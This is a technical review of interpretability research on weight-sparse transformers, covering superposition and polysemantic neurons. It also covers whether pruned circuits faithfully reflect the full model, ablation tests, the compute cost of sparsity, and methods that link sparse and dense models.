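Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers would be a harder test because they learned from ordinary next-token prediction. They have known circuits for closing strings and counting brackets, so clusters in their weights could be compared with these circuits. If the clusters matched the circuits better than random groups did, researchers could use clusters to find circuits that nobody has thought to look for. If the clusters did no better, they would be a poor guide to function even in some of the sparsest language models available.

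## Does weight sparsity reduce superposition?

Clustering puts each neuron in a single group, so a neuron with several unrelated functions doesn't fit well in any group. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, where features outnumber dimensions and have to overlap. Sparse weights should reduce this overlap, but the theory and experiments suggest that the number of neurons matters at least as much as the number of weights.

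### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. It compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers, $Wx$, and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With weights 1 and −1 and zero biases, the network stores $x_1 - x_2$ and rebuilds the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The alternative is to store only the first feature, with weights 1 and 0.

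| Features present | Stored number | Rebuilt | Squared error | Squared error if only the first feature is stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

When only the first feature is present, the second output would be −1, but ReLU turns it into zero. Sharing the dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are present and cancel each other out.

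Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The average error is $2p^2$ if the features share the dimension and $p$ if the network stores only the first. These errors are equal at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of 50. Superposition is worthwhile when features are rare because they are seldom present together.

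The same thing happened when Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls the representation partial if features overlap but some are left out, and full if all are represented.

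In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so even a single active feature interferes with the others. If the directions have length one, the feature adds 0.31 to the output of each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias can remove the 0.31. But the bias also lowers the correct output, so the weights must be larger to compensate.

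High-dimensional spaces can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, training a large sparse network directly might avoid the overlap between features.

### What sparse weights change

Suppose a model spreads a feature evenly over 100 residual channels, and one neuron writes it while three others read it. Each neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to write or read the whole feature, for a total of 400. If the feature has its own channel, each neuron needs only one weight, for a total of four. In general, a neuron needs $m$ weights to read all of a feature spread over $m$ channels, which is why Gao and colleagues expected sparse weights to keep each concept in a few channels.

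This argument is about spreading a feature over many channels, but superposition can also occur within one channel. In the two-feature network, each feature uses a single weight, which is as few as possible, yet the features share their only dimension. A second dimension would let the network store each feature separately, also with two nonzero weights:

| | Dimensions | Nonzero weights in $W$ | Features stored | Superposition |
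|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dimension | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| One weight removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Dimension added | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |

Removing a weight ends the superposition only because the network loses a feature, whereas adding a dimension lets the network keep every feature without superposition. This may be one reason why Frankle and Bau found no increase in the number of interpretable units after pruning, which removed weights but kept the number of units the same.

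It isn't always clear whether a channel holds one feature or two. In the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, one channel is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, like the shared dimension above. We could count this as two features in superposition or as one feature, "quote type", with two values. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature and don't commit to any.

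### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network may have polysemantic neurons even if it has enough neurons to give every feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity* and show that a penalty meant to encourage sparsity can cause it. Their toy model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many neurons as features and an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations. Each training input contains a single feature at strength 1, so the activations equal that feature's weights and the penalty is also an L1 penalty on the weights.

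Polysemantic neurons arise in three steps.

1. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons.
2. Training strengthens large weights more than small ones, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. Each feature ends up with one neuron, usually the one to which it had the largest weight at the start.
3. Some features end up with the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and one feature loses its place there. If the signs are opposite, ReLU removes the interference, as in the two-feature network, and both features stay.

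With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features. A pair starts with the same strongest neuron with probability $1/m$, and the signs are opposite half of the time. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

$$\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, that is 64 accidentally polysemantic neurons if the network has 256 neurons, and still 4 if it has 4,096, or sixteen neurons per feature. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula.

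Such accidents are unusually harmless in this model because two features never occur together. If they sometimes did, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training would favor separating them. Gao and colleagues' procedure also differs, since it has no L1 penalty and lets deleted weights return. But it keeps the largest weights at each step, so features could plausibly come to share a neuron by chance there too. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* also identifies noise in the neurons as a cause.

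Some apparent polysemanticity may come from words that have several meanings. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "financial bank" may only be detecting the word "bank" before later layers distinguish its meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that shared word forms account for most of the overlap it measured in language models, and superposition for only a small remainder. The number of neurons that respond to several things is therefore a poor measure of superposition.

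### How many weights a computation needs

The toy model only stores features, whereas a real network also has to compute new ones from them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that a network can do this in superposition too. They construct a layer that takes in yes-or-no features in superposition and computes whether both features in a pair are present, for many more pairs than the layer has neurons.

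Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove limits on how far this can go. To compute $m'$ features, a network needs at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}\ \text{neurons} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m' \log m'\ \text{parameters}.$$

They also give a construction that comes close to these limits. A layer can store exponentially many features, but under the first limit, the number it can compute is at most roughly the square of its number of neurons.

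For a million features, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, the limits are about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters. A layer that connects 4,500 neurons to 4,500 others has about 20 million weights, so a network with so few neurons would need nearly all its possible connections. A network without superposition could use a separate neuron for each pair of features, with two input weights, one output weight and a bias. It would need a million neurons but only about four million nonzero parameters.

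Four million is less than the 20 million in the limit, but the two figures are consistent. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the limit as applying to the bits of information in the parameters, and the positions of the nonzero weights in a sparse network also carry information. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying which of $N$ weights are nonzero takes about $L_0 \log N$ bits.

By this calculation, superposition saves neurons but not weights, so it would offer little benefit to a network with a limited number of weights and an unlimited number of neurons. But real models also have limited width. Gao and colleagues' models have only thousands of residual channels, whereas sparse autoencoder dictionaries can have millions of entries.

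### More neurons for the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a network gets more neurons but no more nonzero weights. They split each neuron into two or four and divided its input weights among the new neurons, so that no two of them shared an input. The new neurons also needed output weights, so the researchers deleted the smallest weights in the network to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. They then gave the expanded and original networks the same amount of extra training.

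In Kong and colleagues' first example, the task was to determine whether a formula with 32 yes-or-no inputs was true. The inputs formed eight groups of four, called clauses, and the formula was true if every input in at least one clause was "yes". A network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. When they split each neuron in two and kept the inputs of each clause together, accuracy rose to 99.4%, compared with 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

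Their theory explains why even a random split helps. Suppose each input goes to either half of a neuron at random. Two clauses of four inputs each interfere in a given half only if all eight inputs land there, which happens with probability $1/2^8$. The split doubles the number of neurons where this could happen, so the expected number of cases of interference falls by a factor of $2^7 = 128$.

A random split can also separate a clause's inputs. All four land in the same half of a given neuron only about one time in eight, so with eight neurons to split, roughly a third of the clauses would not stay whole in any of them. This may be why the random split did worse than the one that followed the clauses.

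To measure superposition itself, Kong and colleagues used *feature capacity*, the share of a dimension that belongs to a feature alone:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights of feature $i$. The two features that share a dimension in the toy network each have a capacity of 1/2. With a dimension each, they would both have a capacity of 1. Splitting neurons raised the total capacity, and accuracy rose with it. However, the total can't exceed the number of neurons, so a wider network has more room to score well whatever the cause of its better accuracy.

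A control experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, but whose new neurons had overlapping inputs, generally did worse, so the extra neurons alone don't account for the improvement.

The method also improved accuracy on four image datasets, with the largest gains in networks with very few neurons. In one comparison, an expanded network that started with 32 neurons matched a dense one with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Splitting by estimated features was no better than splitting at random, probably because the estimates missed the features the network uses. Kong and colleagues tested small classifiers but no transformers. They measured overlap between features, but not whether people found the neurons easier to understand.

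### Superposition in weight-sparse transformers

The main numerical evidence from Gao and colleagues is that residual stream activations have higher kurtosis in models with sparser weights. A channel that has the value 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 100. A channel that mixes hundreds of independent features would have values close to a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Higher kurtosis therefore suggests that each channel carries fewer features.

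The rise in kurtosis doesn't show that each channel carries only one feature. If two features, each present on 1% of tokens, share a channel with opposite signs, the kurtosis is still about 50. Kurtosis also depends on how features line up with the channels. A model with as many features as channels, all at right angles, has no superposition, but rotating the features away from the channels would lower the kurtosis. Part of the rise may therefore come from features lining up with single channels, which makes the channels easier to interpret but isn't a reduction in superposition.

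Gao and colleagues found concepts much less "smeared" across nodes in weight-sparse models than in dense ones, but some polysemantic nodes remain, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. They suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may be the better solution, even when weights are scarce. Or the models may be too narrow, in which case widening them towards the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would fix the problem. Training much wider models with the same number of nonzero weights could distinguish between these explanations.

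Other design choices make it harder to isolate the effect of weight sparsity. The models also have sparse activations, which discourage them from using many nodes at once. Small attention heads, with 16 channels each, seemed to make the heads more monosemantic, though Gao and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. To keep neurons from dying, training leaves each one at least four nonzero weights. The researchers suspect that this preserves some irrelevant neurons and makes randomly chosen nodes look less monosemantic.

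### Testing one weight at a time

If sparse weights reduce superposition, each weight should more often serve a single function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim collected language-model descriptions of when individual weights matter, which offer a test of this. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words `import` and `from`. Switching it off everywhere raised the model's loss by 0.00042. Switching it back on only at those two words eliminated the entire increase, while switching it back on everywhere else had no effect on the increase.

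The table compares the shares of nonzero weights that passed the strict test, which used ten new samples of text, with the shares that passed easier tests.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample of text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
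| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse story model's share is 1.6 times that of its dense counterpart in the first column and 6.4 times in the last. Many descriptions of dense weights had worked only because of the particular text. In the sparse models, about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples, compared with 47% in Pythia. An earlier summary, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the shares by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

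Looking at weights can reveal more than looking at a neuron's activations. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems to detect numbers. It has nine input weights, and some of them respond specifically to numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speech, but its 20 strongest input weights do several things:

- six raise its activation at words such as "said" and "whispered";
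- three lower it at words such as "thought" and "believed";
- one lowers it at "would" and "could";
- seven respond to commas and full stops;
- three respond to other specific words or patterns.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that verbs of speech and verbs of thought would otherwise share part of their representation. If so, features still overlap in the sparse model, and some of the neuron's few weights cancel the interference.

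The large majority of nonzero weights failed the strictest test even in the sparse models. One possible reason is that some weights have effects too small to distinguish from noise. This is true of all 66 of the speech neuron's other input weights. But most of the weights with the largest effects also failed, so weak effects can't be the only reason.

Other weights may have a simple job that the descriptions can't express, since most descriptions check just one token. The remaining possibility is that a weight really has several unrelated jobs. If a description covers only one of them, which accounts for 60% of the weight's effect, the weight scores 0.6 and fails.

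A weight can also pass without having a single meaning. Some descriptions are just lists of tokens with no obvious connection, such as `th`, `ode` and `b`. The share of unexplained weights is therefore not an estimate of how much superposition remains. Estimating that would require training a sparse and a dense model on data with known features and counting how many features share each dimension.

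## Do the small circuits show what the model really does?

The case for weight-sparse transformers rests on circuits found by an algorithm that searches for the fewest nodes that can do a task. This search selects for right answers, whether or not the full model reaches them the same way. Gao and colleagues therefore also checked that the model fails at the task without the circuit. However, a circuit can pass both tests and still misdescribe how the model does the task.

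### How a search can invent a circuit

Suppose a model chooses between "he" and "she" by adding up the outputs of three nodes, and a positive total means "he". After a male name, node A outputs +4, B outputs −4 and C outputs +1. After a female name, the signs reverse. If male and female names are equally common, each node's average output is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation do the same thing.

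| Nodes left working | Total after a male name | Total after a female name |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (full model) | +1 | −1 |
| A | +4 | −4 |
| B | −4 | +4 |
| C | +1 | −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | −3 | +3 |

In the full model, B cancels A completely, and the answer comes from C. But a search for the smallest circuit that predicts the right pronoun would keep only A, because A alone gives even more confident answers than the full model. Removing A from the full model wouldn't expose the mistake, because the model then chooses the wrong pronoun.

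We could instead require the circuit to match the full model's score. Arora and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the average score on the task and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with every node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ablate the circuit itself, which should leave the model no better than if everything were ablated. Node C passes both tests perfectly. But if we delete only A, every answer is wrong, so A clearly matters. Deleting A and B together looks harmless only because the two errors cancel.

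B alone solves the opposite task, producing "she" after a male name, which the full model never does. In larger networks, a search has far more subsets to choose from. Thirty nodes have about a billion subsets, and some may produce an answer the full model would never give.

Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found that masks alone can make image classifiers with random weights perform well. The weights are untrained, so the performance must come from the choice of which ones to delete. One reader of Drori's post objected that finding a usable screw in enough scrap metal doesn't make real screws uninformative. The objection is fair, because circuits in trained networks may still be real, but the mask results show that good performance isn't enough to establish that.

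### Drori's replication

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers on simple stories, each with two layers. In the sparsest, one weight in 500 was nonzero. Drori then searched for circuits in much the same way as Gao and colleagues, on three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt with one name, such as "when leo ran to the beach,";
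- choosing "him" or "her" after a prompt with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged";
- ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuits by their number of nodes, so the sparse models' circuits have fewer nodes, not only fewer edges between the same nodes. The comparison is rough because Drori didn't match the models' numbers of nonzero weights, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

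The circuits also looked readable. In the two-name task, one node was positive if the first name was female, and it made "him" less likely. The attention head that fed it attended mainly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. But these activations came from the pruned model. Drori found four problems when comparing the circuits with the full models.

First, the search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the target word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Ordinary stories would not teach a model this pattern, yet about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy when choosing from the whole vocabulary. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but 30 nodes is still very few.

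Second, a circuit for the one-name task lacks an important attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. According to Drori, the full model couldn't have worked this way.

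Third, some nodes changed their meaning when the search removed other nodes.

| Task and type of node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Two names, node in the first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Two names, attention output | At the last token, depends on the gender of the first name | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
| Question marks, MLP output | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last token, doesn't show whether the sentence is a question |

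A node's activation depends on earlier nodes, so ablating them can change what the node responds to. A node label based only on the pruned model may therefore be wrong for the full model.

The fourth problem appeared on slightly different prompts. During the search, every two-name prompt had one male and one female name, so two rules fit equally well. Leo and Alex are both male names in these stories.

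| Prompt | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | her |

The full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.89 when the names had opposite genders and 0.81 when they had the same gender, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule. A person could therefore have interpreted one of these circuits correctly and still been wrong about how the full model chose pronouns.

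Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit did much better on a test of this kind. It predicted that the full model would make mistakes on unusual inputs, and the model did. The same type of search can therefore produce both faithful and unfaithful circuits, and testing on new inputs can help to tell them apart.

### Layer normalization as an amplifier

Layer normalization explains part of the problem. Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each write 0.3 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 6. If the whole vector has length 10, the normalized signal is 6/10 = 0.6. Then suppose the search keeps only two of those nodes, which write a total of 0.6. If the rest of the vector has also shrunk, so that the whole vector has length 1, the normalized signal is still 0.6, and the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all 20 did.

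Drori confirmed that pruning shrinks the vector before the final normalization, which then scales it up more than in the full model. To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of text, saved its normalization scales and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the two nodes would then give a signal of only 0.6/10 = 0.06, and the search would have to keep many more of the 20. The real circuits did become much larger at the same loss. (Zhang took a similar precaution with vision transformers.)

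But freezing the scales didn't reliably make circuits faithful. In the two-name task, frozen scales improved same-gender results for circuits from a model with 3,072 residual channels but worsened them for circuits from a model with 1,024. Drori cautions that the search settings were tuned only once for each model and task, so an unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs. There is also a more basic reason not to expect frozen scales to solve the problem fully: they stop the amplification, but the search can still choose deletions whose effects cancel.

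### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Drori used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so the four problems may not apply to the original circuits. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, but later doubted the choice. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it needed about 100 nodes for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post had generally seen smaller circuits with mean ablation.

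Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test, because it can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally and it removes variation that the model may depend on. They argue that unnatural states should hurt performance much more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. This is a good argument for a node chosen at random, but it is weaker for circuits found by a search, because the search looks for the rare combinations that help.

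The choice of ablation matters beyond sparse models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results for several kinds of ablation because switching between them can change a circuit's faithfulness score and even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

### Stricter tests

Gao and colleagues think that some version of *causal scrubbing* is needed for full confidence in a circuit. As they describe it, causal scrubbing sets two conditions:

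1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them must not affect performance.
2. If an explanation calls a node irrelevant, any value that the node takes on other texts must be an acceptable replacement.

By this standard, the circuits aren't fully faithful. They meet the first condition on only some tasks, and in early experiments the second was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation criterion.

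Another approach is to ablate only some of the nodes outside the circuit. A commenter who had seen similar problems in other work suggested choosing these nodes at random, or letting an adversary choose the ones whose ablation does the most damage. To see how the tests differ in the toy model, suppose someone claims that C alone is the circuit.

| Test | Treatment of A and B | Possible totals after a male name |
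|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | Both set to 0 | +1 |
| Values from other texts | Each +4 or −4, drawn separately | +9, +1, +1, −7 |
| Random ablation | Each left on or set to 0 | +5, +1, +1, −3 |
| Adversarial ablation | A set to 0, B left on | −3 |

Mean ablation misses the problem, which the adversary always finds. The two random tests give the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The values for A and B have to be drawn separately from other texts, because they would still cancel if both came from the same text.

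Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built this idea into a method for studying dense models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. For each token, a second network estimates which pieces the model's output depends on. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or fully removed, including combinations that an adversary selects. By this criterion, A and B would both count as important, since removing either alone changes the output.

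On average, a token needed 205 of about 10,000 active pieces. The table shows how far the predictions moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, when the adversary had more steps to find a harmful combination. KL divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

| Steps for the adversary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |

So whether the pieces pass depends on how strong the adversary is. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable. One reason, according to the commenter who proposed adversarial tests, is that an unrestricted adversary can exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. In the commenter's version, the adversary must make a single choice for a whole batch of texts.

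Drori also used a simpler test, checking whether a circuit includes the 20 nodes whose individual removal hurts the task most. All the circuits examined did poorly. But many of the missing nodes had activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects they only keep the rest of the network in its normal range. A circuit that leaves them out may still explain the decision, so Drori isn't convinced this is the right test.

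### Later work on sparse and dense models

Drori concludes that the search is flawed but says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The last step matters because the 16-fold difference Gao and colleagues reported also depends on a search.

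Yan and colleagues provide a partial check. In their sparse-trained model, the circuits weren't necessary for two of the four tasks. The search method may partly explain this, because it ranked nodes by estimated importance instead of learning which ones to keep. The model also lacked the activation sparsity of Gao and colleagues' models, and it was compared with a factorized model rather than an ordinary dense one.

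If a model doesn't need a circuit to do a task, it probably has another way to do it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks that overlap by only 4.1% but both do a two-name task perfectly. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

Beating random circuits isn't enough to show that a circuit reflects what the model really does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. This shows that the search found something useful for the task, but the circuit for Drori's nonsense task would probably beat random sets too.

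Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the ten most important groups of connections in the circuits of the dense model and a 75% sparse one, dividing the number of groups on both lists by the number on either list. On proofs that both models got right, this overlap was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline. The overlap between the ten most important attention heads seemed higher, at 0.67, but many heads had equal scores and the program had listed them in a fixed order. When Sheng and Fu broke these ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

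Sheng and Fu didn't test whether sparse models have smaller circuits, but one of their experiments gives evidence that a sparse model's circuits show what the model does. Some proof steps combine two rules, such as proving "p and q" and then using that to prove "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu took the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combined step but not in the circuits for the separate rules, and ablated them in the full 75% sparse model. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined step fell from between 97.5% and 100% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

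## What sparsity costs, and whether dense models can be read the same way

Even a perfectly faithful circuit in a weight-sparse model explains a model that few people would choose to use. Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models have circuits with 16 times fewer edges than those of dense models of comparable capability, but need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. For comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 124 million weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the compute that sparse models need, and for ways to get similar circuits out of existing dense models.

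### The capability–interpretability frontier

Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss and interpretability by the average number of edges in a model's circuits. A model is on the *capability–interpretability frontier* if no other model has both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Suppose three models have losses of 1.20, 1.25 and 1.30, and circuits of 2,000, 800 and 900 edges. The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't, because the second has a lower loss and smaller circuits.

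The researchers changed their models in three ways, with different results.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Higher | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Generally larger |

Removing weights makes a model easier to read but less capable. Adding neurons without adding nonzero weights improves this tradeoff. The wider model can do anything the narrower one can, since it can leave the extra neurons almost unused, and each neuron has fewer connections on average. Longer training, a standard way to improve language models, didn't improve the tradeoff at the amounts of text tested.

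Making sparse models wider is therefore the most promising way to improve them, but it takes a lot of compute. Doubling a model's width quadruples the number of entries in each weight matrix, even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. On ordinary hardware, the compute required depends on the total number of entries.

### Why zeros still cost compute

In principle, a zero weight needs no calculation, so a matrix with a million entries and 1,000 nonzero weights needs only 1,000 multiplications per token. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, usually do all million multiplications anyway, because they get their speed from special circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

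The chip could skip a block if every weight in it were zero. But the training method of Gao and colleagues keeps only the largest weights nonzero, wherever they are. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights on average, so hardly any block of that size is all zeros.

One alternative is to multiply only the nonzero weights, using the slower, more flexible part of the chip. Gao and colleagues found this faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. That part of the chip is about 16 times slower, which by itself suggests a threshold of about 6%. The measured threshold is probably lower because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

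Another alternative is a pattern that some chips support directly, in which every group of four weights has at least two zeros. It can at most double the speed, and the researchers usually gained less. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the chip would still process 500 entries for each nonzero weight.

Training has further costs that faster multiplication wouldn't remove:

- A deleted weight can return, so each training step calculates the slope of the loss for every weight, including the zeros.
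- The training algorithm stores running averages for every weight. When the researchers kept only the most important averages, the models learned less well.
- The models start dense and lose their weights gradually, so much of training takes place with more connections than the final model has.

Gao and colleagues consider these problems tractable. Their suggested remedies include approximate methods for choosing which weights to keep, better ways to revive neurons that have stopped working, and combining sparse weights with a mixture-of-experts design. But they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, even on specialised chips. If any weight can connect any two neurons, a chip needs extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. This argument is based on hardware design rather than measurement, but it gives a reason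 to doubt that better software alone would close the gap.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Even if the most capable models stay dense, a sparse model could help explain one of them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

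Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training uses three loss terms:

1. The encoder has to predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder has to do the opposite.
2. The dense model runs up to some layer, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model finishes the calculation. The result should match the dense model's own prediction.
3. The sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes, again with the dense model's prediction as the target.

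The last two terms make it harder for the sparse model to reach the same answers through different computations, since each model must continue from the other's intermediate results. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. A model with four attention and four MLP layers has 2⁸ = 256 such mixtures, so the researchers used only those that switch once between sparse and dense.

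The researchers ran two steering tests on a four-layer dense model, pairing it with a different sparse model in each. In the first, the code contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers calculated how the activation of the sparse model's quote-type channel would change if the quote were single, used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations, and added it there. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

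The second test used code that ended in `return True`, after which the model should start a new line, whereas after `while True` it should write a colon. One channel of the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, which end in a colon. Moving this channel towards its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

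These results, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, show that the bridges can be used to find directions in the dense model that affect the right behaviour, but not that the dense model computes quote type with the same circuit. A direction found by comparing the dense model's own activations on single-quoted and double-quoted strings might steer the model just as well. A stronger test would be to use the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake, then check whether the bridged dense model makes it.

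### Factorizing weights that already exist

Bridges still require training a sparse model. Yan and colleagues avoid most of this work with sparse weight decomposition. Their method finds two sparse factors, $A$ and $B$, whose product reproduces a dense matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, subject to a limit on the total number of nonzero entries. It alternates between adjusting $A$ with $B$ fixed and adjusting $B$ with $A$ fixed.

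That is the whole procedure for a single matrix. In the full replacement of GPT-2, the small errors added up, so the nonzero values needed further training. The table shows how much text each step and sparse pretraining used.

| Model | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Factorized GPT-2 after further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse pretraining | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

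The factorized model needed less than 1% as much text, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The method saves compute when a dense model already exists, which is usually the case for someone who wants to explain one.

Yan and colleagues also compared the method with transcoders and other replacements for a single matrix. With the methods matched on how well the model predicted text, the sparse factors gave circuits with fewer edges and units. To test whether factorization alone was responsible, they tried two exact factorizations with dense factors, which needed more edges for the same performance. Part of the difference comes from how edges are counted, because a densely connected unit in the GPT-2 matrix they used has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so it adds 3,840 edges to a circuit even if its function is simple.

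The method can also work from the weights alone, without any text. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, this version came closer to the original weights than the version fitted to sample text (a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415), but the fitted version predicted new text better. Some differences between weight matrices hardly matter on the inputs a model normally receives. The weights-only version could still be useful for following how circuits develop during training, since researchers could apply it at any step without collecting activations.

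There is less evidence that people can understand the new units. Yan and colleagues examined six that were important when the model had to choose a number larger than an earlier one. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. The factorization isn't unique, so a different text sample or sparsity limit may produce different units. In the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one matrix.

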